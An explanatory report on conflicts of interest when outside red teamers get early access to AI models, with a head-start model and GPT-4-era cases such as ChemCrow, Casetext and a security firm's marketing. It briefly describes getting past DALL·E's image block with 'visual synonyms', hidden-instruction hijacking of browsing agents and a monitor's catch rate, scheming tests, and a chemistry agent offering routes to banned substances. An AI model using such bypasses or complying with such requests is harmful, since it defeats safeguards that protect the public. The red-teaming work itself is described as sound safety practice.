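# Conflicts of interest when red teamers gain early access to AI models for their own research or business

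## Who tests AI models before release, and what do they get to see?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often let outsiders try a new model before releasing it to the public. These testers look for ways the model could cause harm, and the company can then add safeguards or hold the model back. Many testers also publish research on AI, run companies that use it or sell advice about it. Early access means being able to use a model, or information about it, before the public or competitors have it. This can help testers in their other work, and that work can also influence what they report about the model.

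Much of this testing is called red teaming, a term from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. In AI it means structured testing that tries to make a system fail or do harm, so the developer can find and fix the flaws. A red teamer might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent. People can do this by hand, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) also covers AI systems that generate attacks in bulk. Developers distinguish red teaming from related tests, such as evaluations that measure how well a model performs a fixed set of dangerous tasks. An external tester is any person or organisation outside the developer that tests a model, by any method.

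### Why developers bring in outsiders

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Its white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. Outsiders find new risks, as when testers of GPT-4o's speech feature noticed that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice. They also find ways round existing safeguards. Testers of DALL·E got past its block on sexual images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the block before launch. Finally, outsiders bring knowledge that a software company may lack. For example, scientists checked how well the o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments.

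The fourth reason is independence. A company can hire a biologist or a hacker, but an employee has a stake in how the employer's product is judged. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts strengthen trust by "reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest". That argument holds only to the extent that the outside experts have no stake of their own, and many of them do.

### Who the testers are

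Many testers are individual experts in a field such as medicine, law or the politics of a region. They typically test alongside a regular job at a university, hospital or firm. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they learn. OpenAI offers all of them direct payment or credit for using its models, and some decline it.

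Security firms also test models for a fee, and they sell security work to other clients. Irregular, for instance, focuses on models' cybersecurity capabilities. Academic groups rely on salaries and grants, and they need publications to get more of either.

Nonprofit evaluators raise most of their money from donors. The best known is METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long and difficult tasks. METR (2026) had an unpaid agreement to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Declining a fee removes one interest, but a nonprofit still needs findings to show its donors and still needs companies to give it access again. An evaluator can also be a vendor. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend, and it also offers a monitoring product, Watcher.

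Governments have set up their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI that Google supported. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Taxpayers fund both, and neither has a product to sell, but both share their government's interests. For example, the American centre's mandate shifted towards national security in 2025.

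Since autumn 2026 some outside testers have worked inside AI companies as "embedded evaluators", with access to some internal models, data and staff. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in September, with the consulting firm Accenture, and admitted a team from METR in October. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

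Their financial interests vary. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that OpenAI will not pay it but will cover its computing costs. Accenture makes part of its money helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it will be evaluating models that its own clients may use. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Goodfire's role is harder to classify. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

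### What testers can see

A tester's access depends first on which version of the model the developer provides. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four versions, listed in the table from least to most privileged access. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a developer teaches a raw model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards are the filters and monitors around the model.

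| Version | What a tester can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Released product | How the complete system behaves for real users, with every safeguard and enforcement measure running | Findings come after the public already has the model |
| Pre-release version with model-level and system-level safeguards | How well some system-level safeguards work, and what abilities post-training has added | May differ from the final product and lack some enforcement or detection measures |
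| Pre-release version with partial safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests, early enough to influence further training | Does not match the safety of the version that will launch |
| Pre-release version without safeguards | What abilities are emerging, early enough to inform the first rounds of post-training | Hard to use, may understate the model's full abilities, and needs separate technical support |

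A model that has not yet gone through post-training can look weaker than it is. To avoid this, developers use "helpful-only" models, which they train to answer every request, including harmful ones. For GPT-5, OpenAI let outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety use the model with and without safeguards, so they could distinguish what it could do from what its safeguards allowed.

How far a tester can look inside the model is a separate matter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort this into three depths:

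- With black-box access, a tester sends the model prompts and reads its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A helpful-only model still counts as black-box if the tester can only put questions to it. So does a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word it produced. The tester may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of the tester's choosing.
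- White-box access opens the model's internal states and training signals in full, and lets the tester change the objective of the fine-tuning as well.

Researchers do not yet use these labels consistently. Hurel and colleagues extend "white-box" to cover training data and development documents, which Charnock and colleagues treat separately as information about the model.

Depth of access matters because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so a dangerous ability may never show up in the answers. Fine-tuning and internal inspection can reveal it, but the same tools carry commercial risk. An expert can work out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities alone. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who review several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Access that improves a safety test is often also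 worth more to a tester with a side business, because it reveals more about the model.

Information about a model can reveal as much as access to the model itself. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information: training data, the set-up the model will run in, the developer's own test results, and the model's safeguards. They combine model access and information into three levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards, and might suit a minor update. AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, including the developer's test methods, for a large jump in ability. AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information, up to full internal test reports, and fits cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation.

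Most outside testers have worked at or near AL1. What they receive at that level can still vary widely, as it did between Anthropic's two Claude Mythos releases of 2026. Before the first release, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, a connection that lets software query a model. Anthropic supplied only a little extra information, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the tasks alone. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR relied mainly on that information and supplemented it with its own tests. More access of this kind makes a report better informed but also more dependent on what the developer chose to supply.

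Timing has also limited outside testers, who until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI's o3 model was an exception. METR, Apollo, the security firm Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Apollo argues that testing at the end misses harm that arises while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Its example is an attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems made on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The argument seems sound, but Apollo was not a neutral party because within two months it had an embedded role at OpenAI.

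Assessors' internal access can now extend well beyond the model itself. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and may talk with researchers, among other things, depending on the evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". Transluce expressly rejects that description for its own pilot at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

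Some of the models testers see may never be released to the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared the most capable models they were using internally, and METR did not tie the exercise to any launch.

### How long testers get

AI companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits them to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Evaluators have often had far less time. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1. The embedded pilots have run longer. Transluce's lasted six weeks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six whose pilot lasted four months.

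In one to three weeks, a tester can usually run existing tests and catch the obvious flaws. Designing a new test, or repeating one that went wrong, takes longer. Developers have reasons to resist longer evaluations, which tie up their staff and can delay a launch. The model may also change so much during testing that the tester assesses a version nobody will use. Each extra day of testing before launch also disadvantages people without early access, because it lengthens the tester's head start, the time between its first access and the model's public release. If the company keeps a model for internal use, the head start has no fixed end.

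### Unfair gain and biased findings

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest could sway someone's judgement about their primary duty. An external tester's primary duty is to assess risk honestly. Their secondary interests may include a fee, a paper, a product or the hope of being invited to test the next model. Most of these interests are respectable, and a tester who has them may still report honestly.

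Readers can seldom check a tester's findings, because hardly anyone else can repeat a test on an unreleased model. Even giving testers the deepest access does not solve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers must take much of the reasoning behind them on trust, and a tester's other interests directly affect how much trust it deserves.

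Early access can also give testers an unfair advantage over rivals who have to wait, a risk of red teaming that Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners." This harms competing researchers and businesses, whereas findings biased by a tester's interests harm the people who rely on the report, who may include the developer.

An unfair advantage over competitors and an inaccurate report are separate problems. Suppose a security consultant spends three weeks with an unreleased model and reports every flaw accurately. On launch day, the consultant's firm starts selling a protection tool for that model, which competitors need a month to match. The competitors have reason to complain. Now suppose the consultant sells and publishes nothing, but rates a serious flaw as moderate to win the developer's next contract. The report is wrong, although no competitor has lost anything. Making the consultant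 wait a month before selling the tool would resolve the first case but not the second.

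## How does early access help a tester's own research or business?

Ahmad and colleagues list "Picking early winners" as one of six limitations of external red teaming in their white paper. They write that red teamers often have research interests or other stakes of their own and receive models early, "potentially giving them an unfair advantage in research or business ventures". They say this issue needs addressing to keep the process fair, but they do not propose how. They do suggest remedies for other limitations, such as mental health support, fair pay and informed consent to protect testers from psychological harm.

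OpenAI staff had faced a similar question about GPT-3, a language model the company let a vetted group of developers and businesses use commercially while scholars were still examining it for bias. In 2021 a journalist asked Sandhini Agarwal, who later co-wrote the white paper, whether that made sense. Agarwal replied that OpenAI had so far done both in parallel, and "maybe that should change for future models". The exchange appears in a 2022 Vox article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI.

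OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2 through a small research preview in 2022. In its account of the preview's risks, quoted in the Vox article, the company warned that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". That warning was about investment across the field, and the 2024 white paper applies the same concern to individual testers.

### How testers can gain

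Academic credit goes mostly to whoever publishes first. A tester who notices an unexpected ability in an unreleased model can design a study and collect data before rivals know about the ability. For example, red teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, which writes data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then tested whether one model could encrypt or compress a message for another to recover. A researcher without access would have had no reason yet to ask that question about GPT-4.

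Testers can also turn their test prompts into research. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI took red teamers' prompts for its DALL·E 3 image generator, used GPT-4 to produce many more like them, and turned them all into an automated safety test. If the contract allows it, a tester could similarly build a public benchmark, which later researchers would cite when they used it.

Early access lets a business plan around abilities that its competitors cannot yet see. For example, a start-up that helps law firms review contracts might find, while testing a new model, that the model can follow a 500-page agreement that the previous one could not. The start-up can then redesign its product, adjust it using the test version and launch on release day. It can also drop any feature that the new model makes unnecessary, while competitors keep paying engineers to build the same feature.

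Reaching customers first may also help a product keep them, though the evidence is thin. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI chat assistant users, found that the 100 respondents who started with ChatGPT gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.16, while the 39 who came to it from a different assistant gave it 2.82. This exploratory comparison used a small sample and cannot show that coming first caused the higher score, since people who have already left one assistant may be harder to please.

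The commercial value of access is clearest in cybersecurity. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. They now also compete on access to models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), because AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced systems. Axios was describing programmes for customers, but a security firm that tests a model before launch can get a similar benefit sooner.

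Practice with a model is useful even if the tester learns no secrets. Two people can get very different results from the same model, depending on how they phrase a request, divide up a task and check the answer. They learn much of this by trial and error, and must relearn some of it for each new model. A tester who spends three weeks attacking a model finds out which instructions it ignores and which settings make it perform best. The tester may also have written testing software that they can adapt for other work. Even if a contract requires them to delete their files, they will still remember which approaches failed.

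Testers may also learn roughly when a model will come out and how good it is. They could use this to trade shares in companies that the release will affect, or to bet on prediction markets, where people wager on events such as a model's launch date. For example, a bet might cost 30 cents and pay $1 if a company releases its model by the end of the month. A tester who knows that the launch is planned for two weeks away, and puts the chance of a delay at 10%, can expect a profit of 60 cents on each bet. That money comes from whoever took the other side, who may have nothing to do with AI research. Insider-trading law covers some of these trades, but they don't produce a paper or product that might arouse suspicion.

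For some testers, the most valuable gain is the association with a well-known developer. Clients cannot easily judge an AI security firm's past work, because much of it is confidential, so they may take its selection by a leading AI company as a sign of quality. Donors and grant committees may do the same. The advantage can build up, because new clients pay for more staff and a larger team is better placed to win the next invitation. In 2023, when OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside testers, it promised to emphasise new perspectives in later projects, which would weaken this cycle.

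A tester may also use knowledge of one developer's methods to help another. OpenAI's instructions to red teamers can describe the model's known weaknesses, its existing safeguards and the risks the company most wants tested. Suppose a tester learns that a developer abandoned a filter because it blocked too many harmless requests, and a year later advises a competing developer against using the same filter. The competitor saves months of work, even though the tester copied no documents and may not remember where the idea came from.

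Charnock and colleagues consider it unlikely that evaluators would leak proprietary information, although those with enough access could. Their view seems more convincing for deliberate leaks than for advice of this kind, which would be very hard to detect. The developer has reason to guard against both because it would bear the loss, but it has much less reason to protect the researchers and firms that compete with its testers.

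### How much is a head start worth?

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the tester's advantage in a race to publish. One tester and *n* rivals all want to publish the same finding, and each needs *m* weeks on average to complete the study. The tester starts *L* weeks before the model's release, and the rivals start on release day.

Actual finishing times vary around the average and follow an exponential distribution, so someone who is still working has the same chance of finishing in the coming week however long they have already spent. This is unrealistic, but it keeps the mathematics short.

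The tester can finish first in two ways. One is to complete the study during the head start, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−L/m). Otherwise the race effectively begins again on release day, because the tester's earlier work no longer counts. The tester is then one of *n* + 1 equal competitors and wins with probability 1/(n+1). Adding the two possibilities gives the tester's total chance of finishing first:

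P = 1 − e^(−L/m) + e^(−L/m) × 1/(n+1) = 1 − e^(−L/m) × n/(n+1)

The table shows the results for nine rivals and a study that takes 10 weeks on average.

| Head start | Tester's chance of finishing first | Each rival's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 week | 19% | 9% |
| 2 weeks | 26% | 8% |
| 4 weeks | 40% | 7% |
| 8 weeks | 60% | 4% |

Four weeks of early access therefore quadruple the tester's chance. The relative gain is larger when there are more rivals. With 99 rivals instead of nine, the same head start raises the tester's chance from 1% to 34%, because a tester who finishes before the rivals start cannot be overtaken, however many there are.

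The head start also matters more for quick studies. A four-week head start gives the tester a 67% chance of finishing first against nine rivals if the work takes four weeks on average, but 19% if it takes 40. Early access is therefore most valuable for the short, obvious papers that many researchers will try to write as soon as a model comes out.

The 40% figure could be too low because the exponential distribution lets a lucky rival finish within days, and few real studies can be done that quickly. If everyone needed exactly 10 weeks, the tester would always win, even with a head start of one day. The figure could also be too high because testers have to spend time on the work the developer gave them. A tester who could work on the study at only half speed during the four weeks would have a 26% chance of finishing first, the same as with a two-week head start at full speed.

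If the NDA forbids the tester to publish until release day, the tester's chance is still 40%. A tester who finishes early can hold the paper and publish it on release day, when rivals are just starting. The ban stops the tester from revealing the model early, but it doesn't protect rivals from the tester's head start.

Early users of DALL·E 2 also gained an advantage, although they had joined a preview and were not necessarily red teamers. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI gave users the right to sell their images, including those made during the preview, the technology news site Slashdot reported. People with early access could therefore have built up a stock to sell as soon as sales were allowed. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company opened the preview to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in March and ended the waiting list in September.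 The earliest users thus had about six months more practice than people who joined after the waiting list ended.

A longer publication ban could in principle remove the advantage. In the example, if the tester keeps working on the study, extending the ban to about 12 days after release brings the tester's chance back to 10%. A four-week extension cuts it to less than 2%, which would punish people for testing. These figures depend heavily on how much finishing times vary. If every study took exactly 10 weeks, the tester would finish six weeks after release, and a 12-day extension would have no effect. A developer is very unlikely to know enough about its testers' research to choose the right length.

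Forbidding testers to work on their own studies during the testing period is more reliable. The tester then starts on release day with everyone else and has a 10% chance. Practice with the model may still help. If it cuts the tester's average time from 10 weeks to eight, the chance rises to 12%, still far below 40%. The ban would not stop a tester from placing bets or winning clients through the association.

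### When is the advantage unfair?

The advantage testers gain from early access is not necessarily unfair. One defence is that it is a fair reward for tedious and sometimes distressing work that benefits everyone who later uses the model. A developer can also argue that nobody is entitled to see its product on the same day as everyone else. Companies often show new products to business partners first, and few people object.

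This defence is strongest for an unpaid expert who gives up evenings to do the work. It is weaker for members of the Red Teaming Network. OpenAI pays them for each project, and membership does not stop them from publishing or pursuing other opportunities, though NDAs often apply, so they can receive both a fee and a head start for the same work. The value of the head start also depends little on how well they test. Four weeks of access might greatly help a researcher in a crowded field but be of no use to a retired chemist who does the same testing.

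In the example, the head start raises the tester's chance of publishing first by 30 percentage points and lowers the nine rivals' combined chance by the same amount, while the developer loses nothing. Readers gain little from the tester's private study, because the first paper appears on average only about two days sooner after release than it would have without the head start. This would be less objectionable if developers described these testers as launch partners, but they present them as independent assessors, and outsiders accept the secrecy because it serves safety.

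Another view is that the advantage is unfair if access was not open to competition. According to the framework in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who receives access and in what form. The paper cites research showing that people from the Global South are consistently under-represented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society.

OpenAI's Red Teaming Network was partly open to competition. OpenAI invited applications from around the world in more than 20 fields and did not require experience with AI. But OpenAI still chose which members worked on each project, and any developer that wants to keep a model secret will find it hard to advertise every test.

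Open selection is fairer even when only one person can win. If the ten researchers in the example drew lots for the tester's place, the nine who lost would be worse off afterwards, but all ten would have started with the same 10% chance of publishing first. In practice, however, selection depends on expertise, and people who have tested earlier models have had more chance to acquire it.

Admitting more testers does not fully solve the problem either, because it spreads the advantage among more people but leaves those outside the programme further behind. If the developer gave five of the ten researchers a four-week head start, each of those five would have a 19% chance of publishing first, and each of the others just over 1%, down from 7% with only one tester.

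Open selection also cannot settle every case. A tester who won a place through a fair contest would still be wrong to bet on the model's release date. A developer that privately approached the retired chemist would not be harming any competitor, because the chemist has no paper to write and nothing to sell.

The bet is wrong because the developer granted access for a different purpose. On this third view, an advantage is unfair if the tester uses access for anything beyond the task it was meant for. An accountant who trades on a client's unpublished results commits the same kind of wrong, even if the accountant worked hard and the firm won the contract fairly. A developer can make the boundary explicit with a purpose limit, a contract rule that confines access to the agreed assessment. Experience is harder to confine, because testers will inevitably use what they have learned about prompting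 in later work, and it seems unreasonable to call that misuse.

A more serious objection is that the developer decides what early access is for. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to use unreleased models in their own studies, with applications closing in January 2025. Researchers could build new evaluations or demonstrate dangerous abilities, and OpenAI encouraged scenarios that were impossible with widely used models. Publishing such work would be well within the programme's purpose, but a rival working on the same question without access would lose just as much as if the researcher had broken a rule.

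Purpose and openness therefore make a better test of fairness together than either does alone. Using access beyond its agreed purpose is unfair however the developer chose the tester. Where the purpose includes the tester's own research or business, fairness depends on whether competitors had a real chance to obtain the same access. By this standard, the bet is unfair, while a paper from OpenAI's openly advertised research programme is much easier to defend. Whether the security consultant can fairly launch a protection tool on release day depends on the contract and on how the developer chose the consultant. If the contract allowed the tool but the developer had considered only its friends for the job, the consultant would have broken no rule, but competitors would have a fair complaint against the developer.

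## What have early testers gained in practice?

The best-documented gains come from GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Red teamers had used it for months by then, as had a legal software company that was building a product on it and researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor. The company was a customer and Microsoft was a partner, so their cases are analogies for profiting from safety testing rather than examples of it. They still show what a head start can be worth to people who are free to use it.

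| Early user | Role | Access before release | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew White, a chemist | Red teamer hired by OpenAI | About six months | Co-wrote a paper on a GPT-4 chemistry system about four weeks after release |
| Casetext, a legal software company | Launch customer | About five months | Launched a GPT-4 product shortly before release, and sold itself for $650 million five months after it |
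| Microsoft researchers | Employees of OpenAI's partner | Early version, still in development | Published a long study of GPT-4's abilities eight days after release |
| An employee of ControlPlane, a security firm | Red teamer on four later OpenAI products | Length not public | The firm advertises the work to potential clients |

None of these cases shows misconduct. People who publish or sell early break no rule if they stay within the terms they agreed with the developer. Casetext received access solely to build something to sell.

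### Chemistry papers within weeks of release

White began using early versions of GPT-4 in September 2022, according to his employer, the University of Rochester. OpenAI had hired him for its red team, and the university called his position "privileged access" in *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names 41 of the more than 50 testers, including White.

In the same report, OpenAI described a red-team test that connected GPT-4 to outside tools, including a literature search, a molecule look-up and a check on whether a chemical was for sale. With these tools, the tester got the model to find alternative chemicals that anyone could buy. OpenAI did not say which red teamer ran the test.

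About four weeks after the release, White and three colleagues posted a preprint (a paper not yet through peer review) on ChemCrow, a system that also connects GPT-4 to chemistry tools. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A user asks for something, such as a way to make an insect repellent. GPT-4 writes down what information is needed next, then names a tool and its input. The program pauses the model, runs the tool and returns the result to GPT-4, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer. The tools include a literature search, a molecule look-up and a price check.

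Given that overlap, White's testing probably gave the group some useful practice, and perhaps the idea for the study. The overlap does not show that the group did the study during the testing period. If White had been free to do the study then, the paper might have come out on release day rather than four weeks later.

A group with no known early access built a very similar system at about the same time. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) describes a system in which GPT-4 searched the web, read equipment manuals and wrote code to control laboratory robots. The system planned two well-known types of reaction and ran them on a liquid-handling robot, and chemical analysis confirmed that both had worked. The manuscript is dated 11 April 2023, 28 days after GPT-4's release.

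Boiko and colleagues write that GPT-4's published results inspired their project. None of them is among the red teamers OpenAI named, but that list omits at least ten people, so some of them could still have been red teamers. They also ran a small safety test, asking their system to make 11 illegal drugs and chemical weapons. It offered a way to make four of them, refused five only after searching the web, and refused two immediately. If the group started when GPT-4 was released, a month of ordinary access was enough to build a comparable system and produce a worrying safety finding.

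If the simple race calculation is right, this result is surprising. A tester with 26 weeks' early access and a study that takes 10 weeks on average should beat a single rival about 96% of the time, but here the two finished at roughly the same time. White may have spent most of the six months on work for OpenAI, or the contract may have kept him from starting his own study. The idea may also have been so obvious that many chemists would have tried it as soon as they could.

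The comparison has two weaknesses, however. Boiko and colleagues cited ChemCrow in their April manuscript, so they evidently knew about it before posting. They may have learned something from White's group, in which case they were not fully independent rivals. They may also have built much of their system with older models before GPT-4 came out.

The journal publication dates do not suggest a lasting lead for the red teamer either. Boiko's group published a revised version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, in *Nature* in December 2023. The journal version of the ChemCrow paper followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2024. The length of peer review can vary widely for reasons unrelated to early access, so the order of publication is weak evidence.

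ChemCrow also grew after the first preprint. By October 2023, the paper had six authors and described 18 tools. The system had run the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts on an IBM robot, and had helped find a new light-absorbing molecule. Some of this work may date from after GPT-4's release, when White's group no longer had an advantage over other users. Using the robot also required separate access, which IBM's team granted only for the syntheses in the paper.

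White also gained in ways that are harder to measure. In April 2023 he co-wrote a second paper, on using language models to choose which catalysts to test. He also wrote a commentary for *Nature Reviews Chemistry* on the future of language models in the field, and the university mentioned his red-team role when it publicised the piece. His six months of using GPT-4 made him an obvious person for journalists to interview, and the Financial Times (2023) spoke to him and other red teamers a month after the model's release.

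### Other researchers

Several other GPT-4 red teamers later published research about attacking language models. Dan Hendrycks, Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika co-wrote HarmBench, a standard set of tests for comparing attacks. Maarten Sap co-wrote WildTeaming, a study that draws on tricks ordinary users had tried on chatbots. Ahmad and colleagues cite both papers in their white paper and date them to 2024. By then any researcher could use GPT-4, so the red teamers' head start was over. Their experience on the red team might still have helped, but these four already worked on closely related problems.

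The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, may have gained more from recognition than from any single paper. OpenAI let it test whether GPT-4 could act on its own in the world, and described the results in the technical report. Boiko's group cited that testing in both versions of its chemistry paper. The centre's evaluation team later became METR, which has since tested many more unreleased models. The GPT-4 work probably helped it win those invitations, although very few organisations could have done such testing in 2022.

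OpenAI's later early-access programme was meant for safety researchers' own studies. OpenAI listed three published works as examples to follow: METR's comparison of AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks, Apollo Research's tests for scheming, and AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents will carry out harmful requests.

Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft were able to experiment with GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it because they worked for OpenAI's partner. They published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* on 22 March 2023, when researchers elsewhere had had the model for eight days. Both chemistry groups later cited the paper. It is probably the clearest example of early access producing an influential publication, but it isn't a gain from red teaming.

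### A launch customer worth $650 million

Casetext gained much more. OpenAI approached the company in October 2022, and work began on CoCounsel, an assistant for lawyers that would use GPT-4, according to National Magazine's *Law's AI revolution is here*. CoCounsel reviews documents, drafts legal research memos, prepares lawyers to question witnesses and analyses contracts.

LawSites' *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reported that Casetext launched CoCounsel shortly before GPT-4's release and then confirmed that it ran on the new model. Casetext could therefore present a GPT-4 product to lawyers before OpenAI had announced GPT-4. Two days after the release, Casetext co-founder Pablo Arredondo said that the waiting list was growing and that Fortune 500 companies were among those trying CoCounsel.

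Arredondo and a Casetext colleague, Shang Gao, also worked on one of the best-known studies of GPT-4, testing it on the bar exam with the legal scholars Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of about 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, high enough to pass everywhere that uses it. The journal version came out in April 2024, but the four released their results on 14 March 2023 as part of the GPT-4 launch event, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*.

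OpenAI's technical report thanks the four as collaborators, separately from the red teamers. Their study was a test of ability that OpenAI wanted to publicise, and nobody without access could have published first. Casetext then used the result to market its product, CoCounsel, although the exam had tested GPT-4 rather than CoCounsel. The company's *Study on Impressive UBE Score by GPT-4* reminded readers that GPT-4 powered CoCounsel and listed coverage in The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and a late-night television show.

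Thomson Reuters (2023) completed its purchase of Casetext for $650 million in cash on 17 August 2023. It told investors that OpenAI had given Casetext early access to GPT-4, which had allowed Casetext to develop products and refine legal uses. This is good evidence that Thomson Reuters saw the head start as an attraction. It does not show how much the head start was worth, and buyers have reason to make their purchases sound impressive.

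It is very hard to say how much of the price came from early access. Casetext had existed since 2013 and had more than 10,000 law firms and corporate legal departments as customers. But it had only 104 employees, so Thomson Reuters paid over $6 million per employee, which suggests it was paying largely for what it expected CoCounsel to become. By August, Casetext's exclusive use of GPT-4 had ended, and competitors could build on it too.

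The length of the head start may explain why it still mattered. Casetext took about five months to go from OpenAI's first approach to a product on the market. A competitor that started on release day and worked at the same speed would have been ready in mid-August, just as Thomson Reuters completed its purchase of Casetext. By then, Casetext had spent five months signing up customers and learning from their complaints.

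No safety rule prevented Casetext from using its early access to develop products, because OpenAI had granted access for that purpose. Rivals could still object that OpenAI approached one firm privately, and security firms could make a similar complaint about the customer programmes that Axios described.

### Red teaming as an advertisement

A red teamer's employer can benefit without launching a product. *OpenAI*, a case study on the security firm ControlPlane's website, describes how its employee Torin van den Bulk tested GPT-4o, Operator, o3-mini and Deep Research, which OpenAI released between May 2024 and February 2025. Operator and Deep Research can browse the web, and van den Bulk's attacks included trying to hijack such systems with hidden instructions. ControlPlane ends the page by inviting readers to look at its AI security services.

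This is a direct example of the gain by association that early access can bring. The case study says that van den Bulk contributed as an external red teamer, and it links to the Red Teaming Network, which people join as individuals. But it appears alongside case studies about paying clients, including the internet infrastructure company Verisign, so a potential customer might reasonably conclude that OpenAI had picked ControlPlane as a firm.

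Most of the impressive figures on the page also describe the work of many people. For example, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries examined GPT-4o. For Operator, ControlPlane reports that a monitor for hidden instructions went from catching 79% of attacks to catching 99%, on a test set of 77. OpenAI built the monitor and published these numbers in its own safety report, which ControlPlane credits. The page does not separate van den Bulk's contribution from everyone else's.

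None of this is improper if OpenAI allowed ControlPlane to mention the work. Consultants routinely advertise past projects, and the experience is relevant to what ControlPlane sells. There is no public evidence that a client hired the firm because of the page, so it is unclear how much the firm gained, but it must have expected some benefit from writing the case study.

### Did early access cause the gains?

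OpenAI's white paper calls this problem "picking early winners", which could mean either that early access makes testers successful or that developers choose testers who were already successful and would have done well anyway. Both probably happen, and the known cases provide a lot of evidence for the second.

OpenAI chose the GPT-4 red teamers for their previous research or experience in the areas it wanted to test. Some had co-written tests that OpenAI used on the model. Hendrycks, Basart and Mazeika had co-written MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Sap had co-written RealToxicityPrompts, which OpenAI used to check how often GPT-4 produced toxic text. Another red teamer, Melanie Subbiah, had co-written OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

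White's group was also unusually well prepared. He and his ChemCrow co-author Sam Cox had already co-written a study of how much chemistry earlier language models knew. ChemCrow's literature search used a program White had written, and its tool for predicting reactions was based on a model that another co-author, Philippe Schwaller, had helped create in 2019. With this preparation, the group would probably have been among the first to publish on GPT-4 even if it had started on release day.

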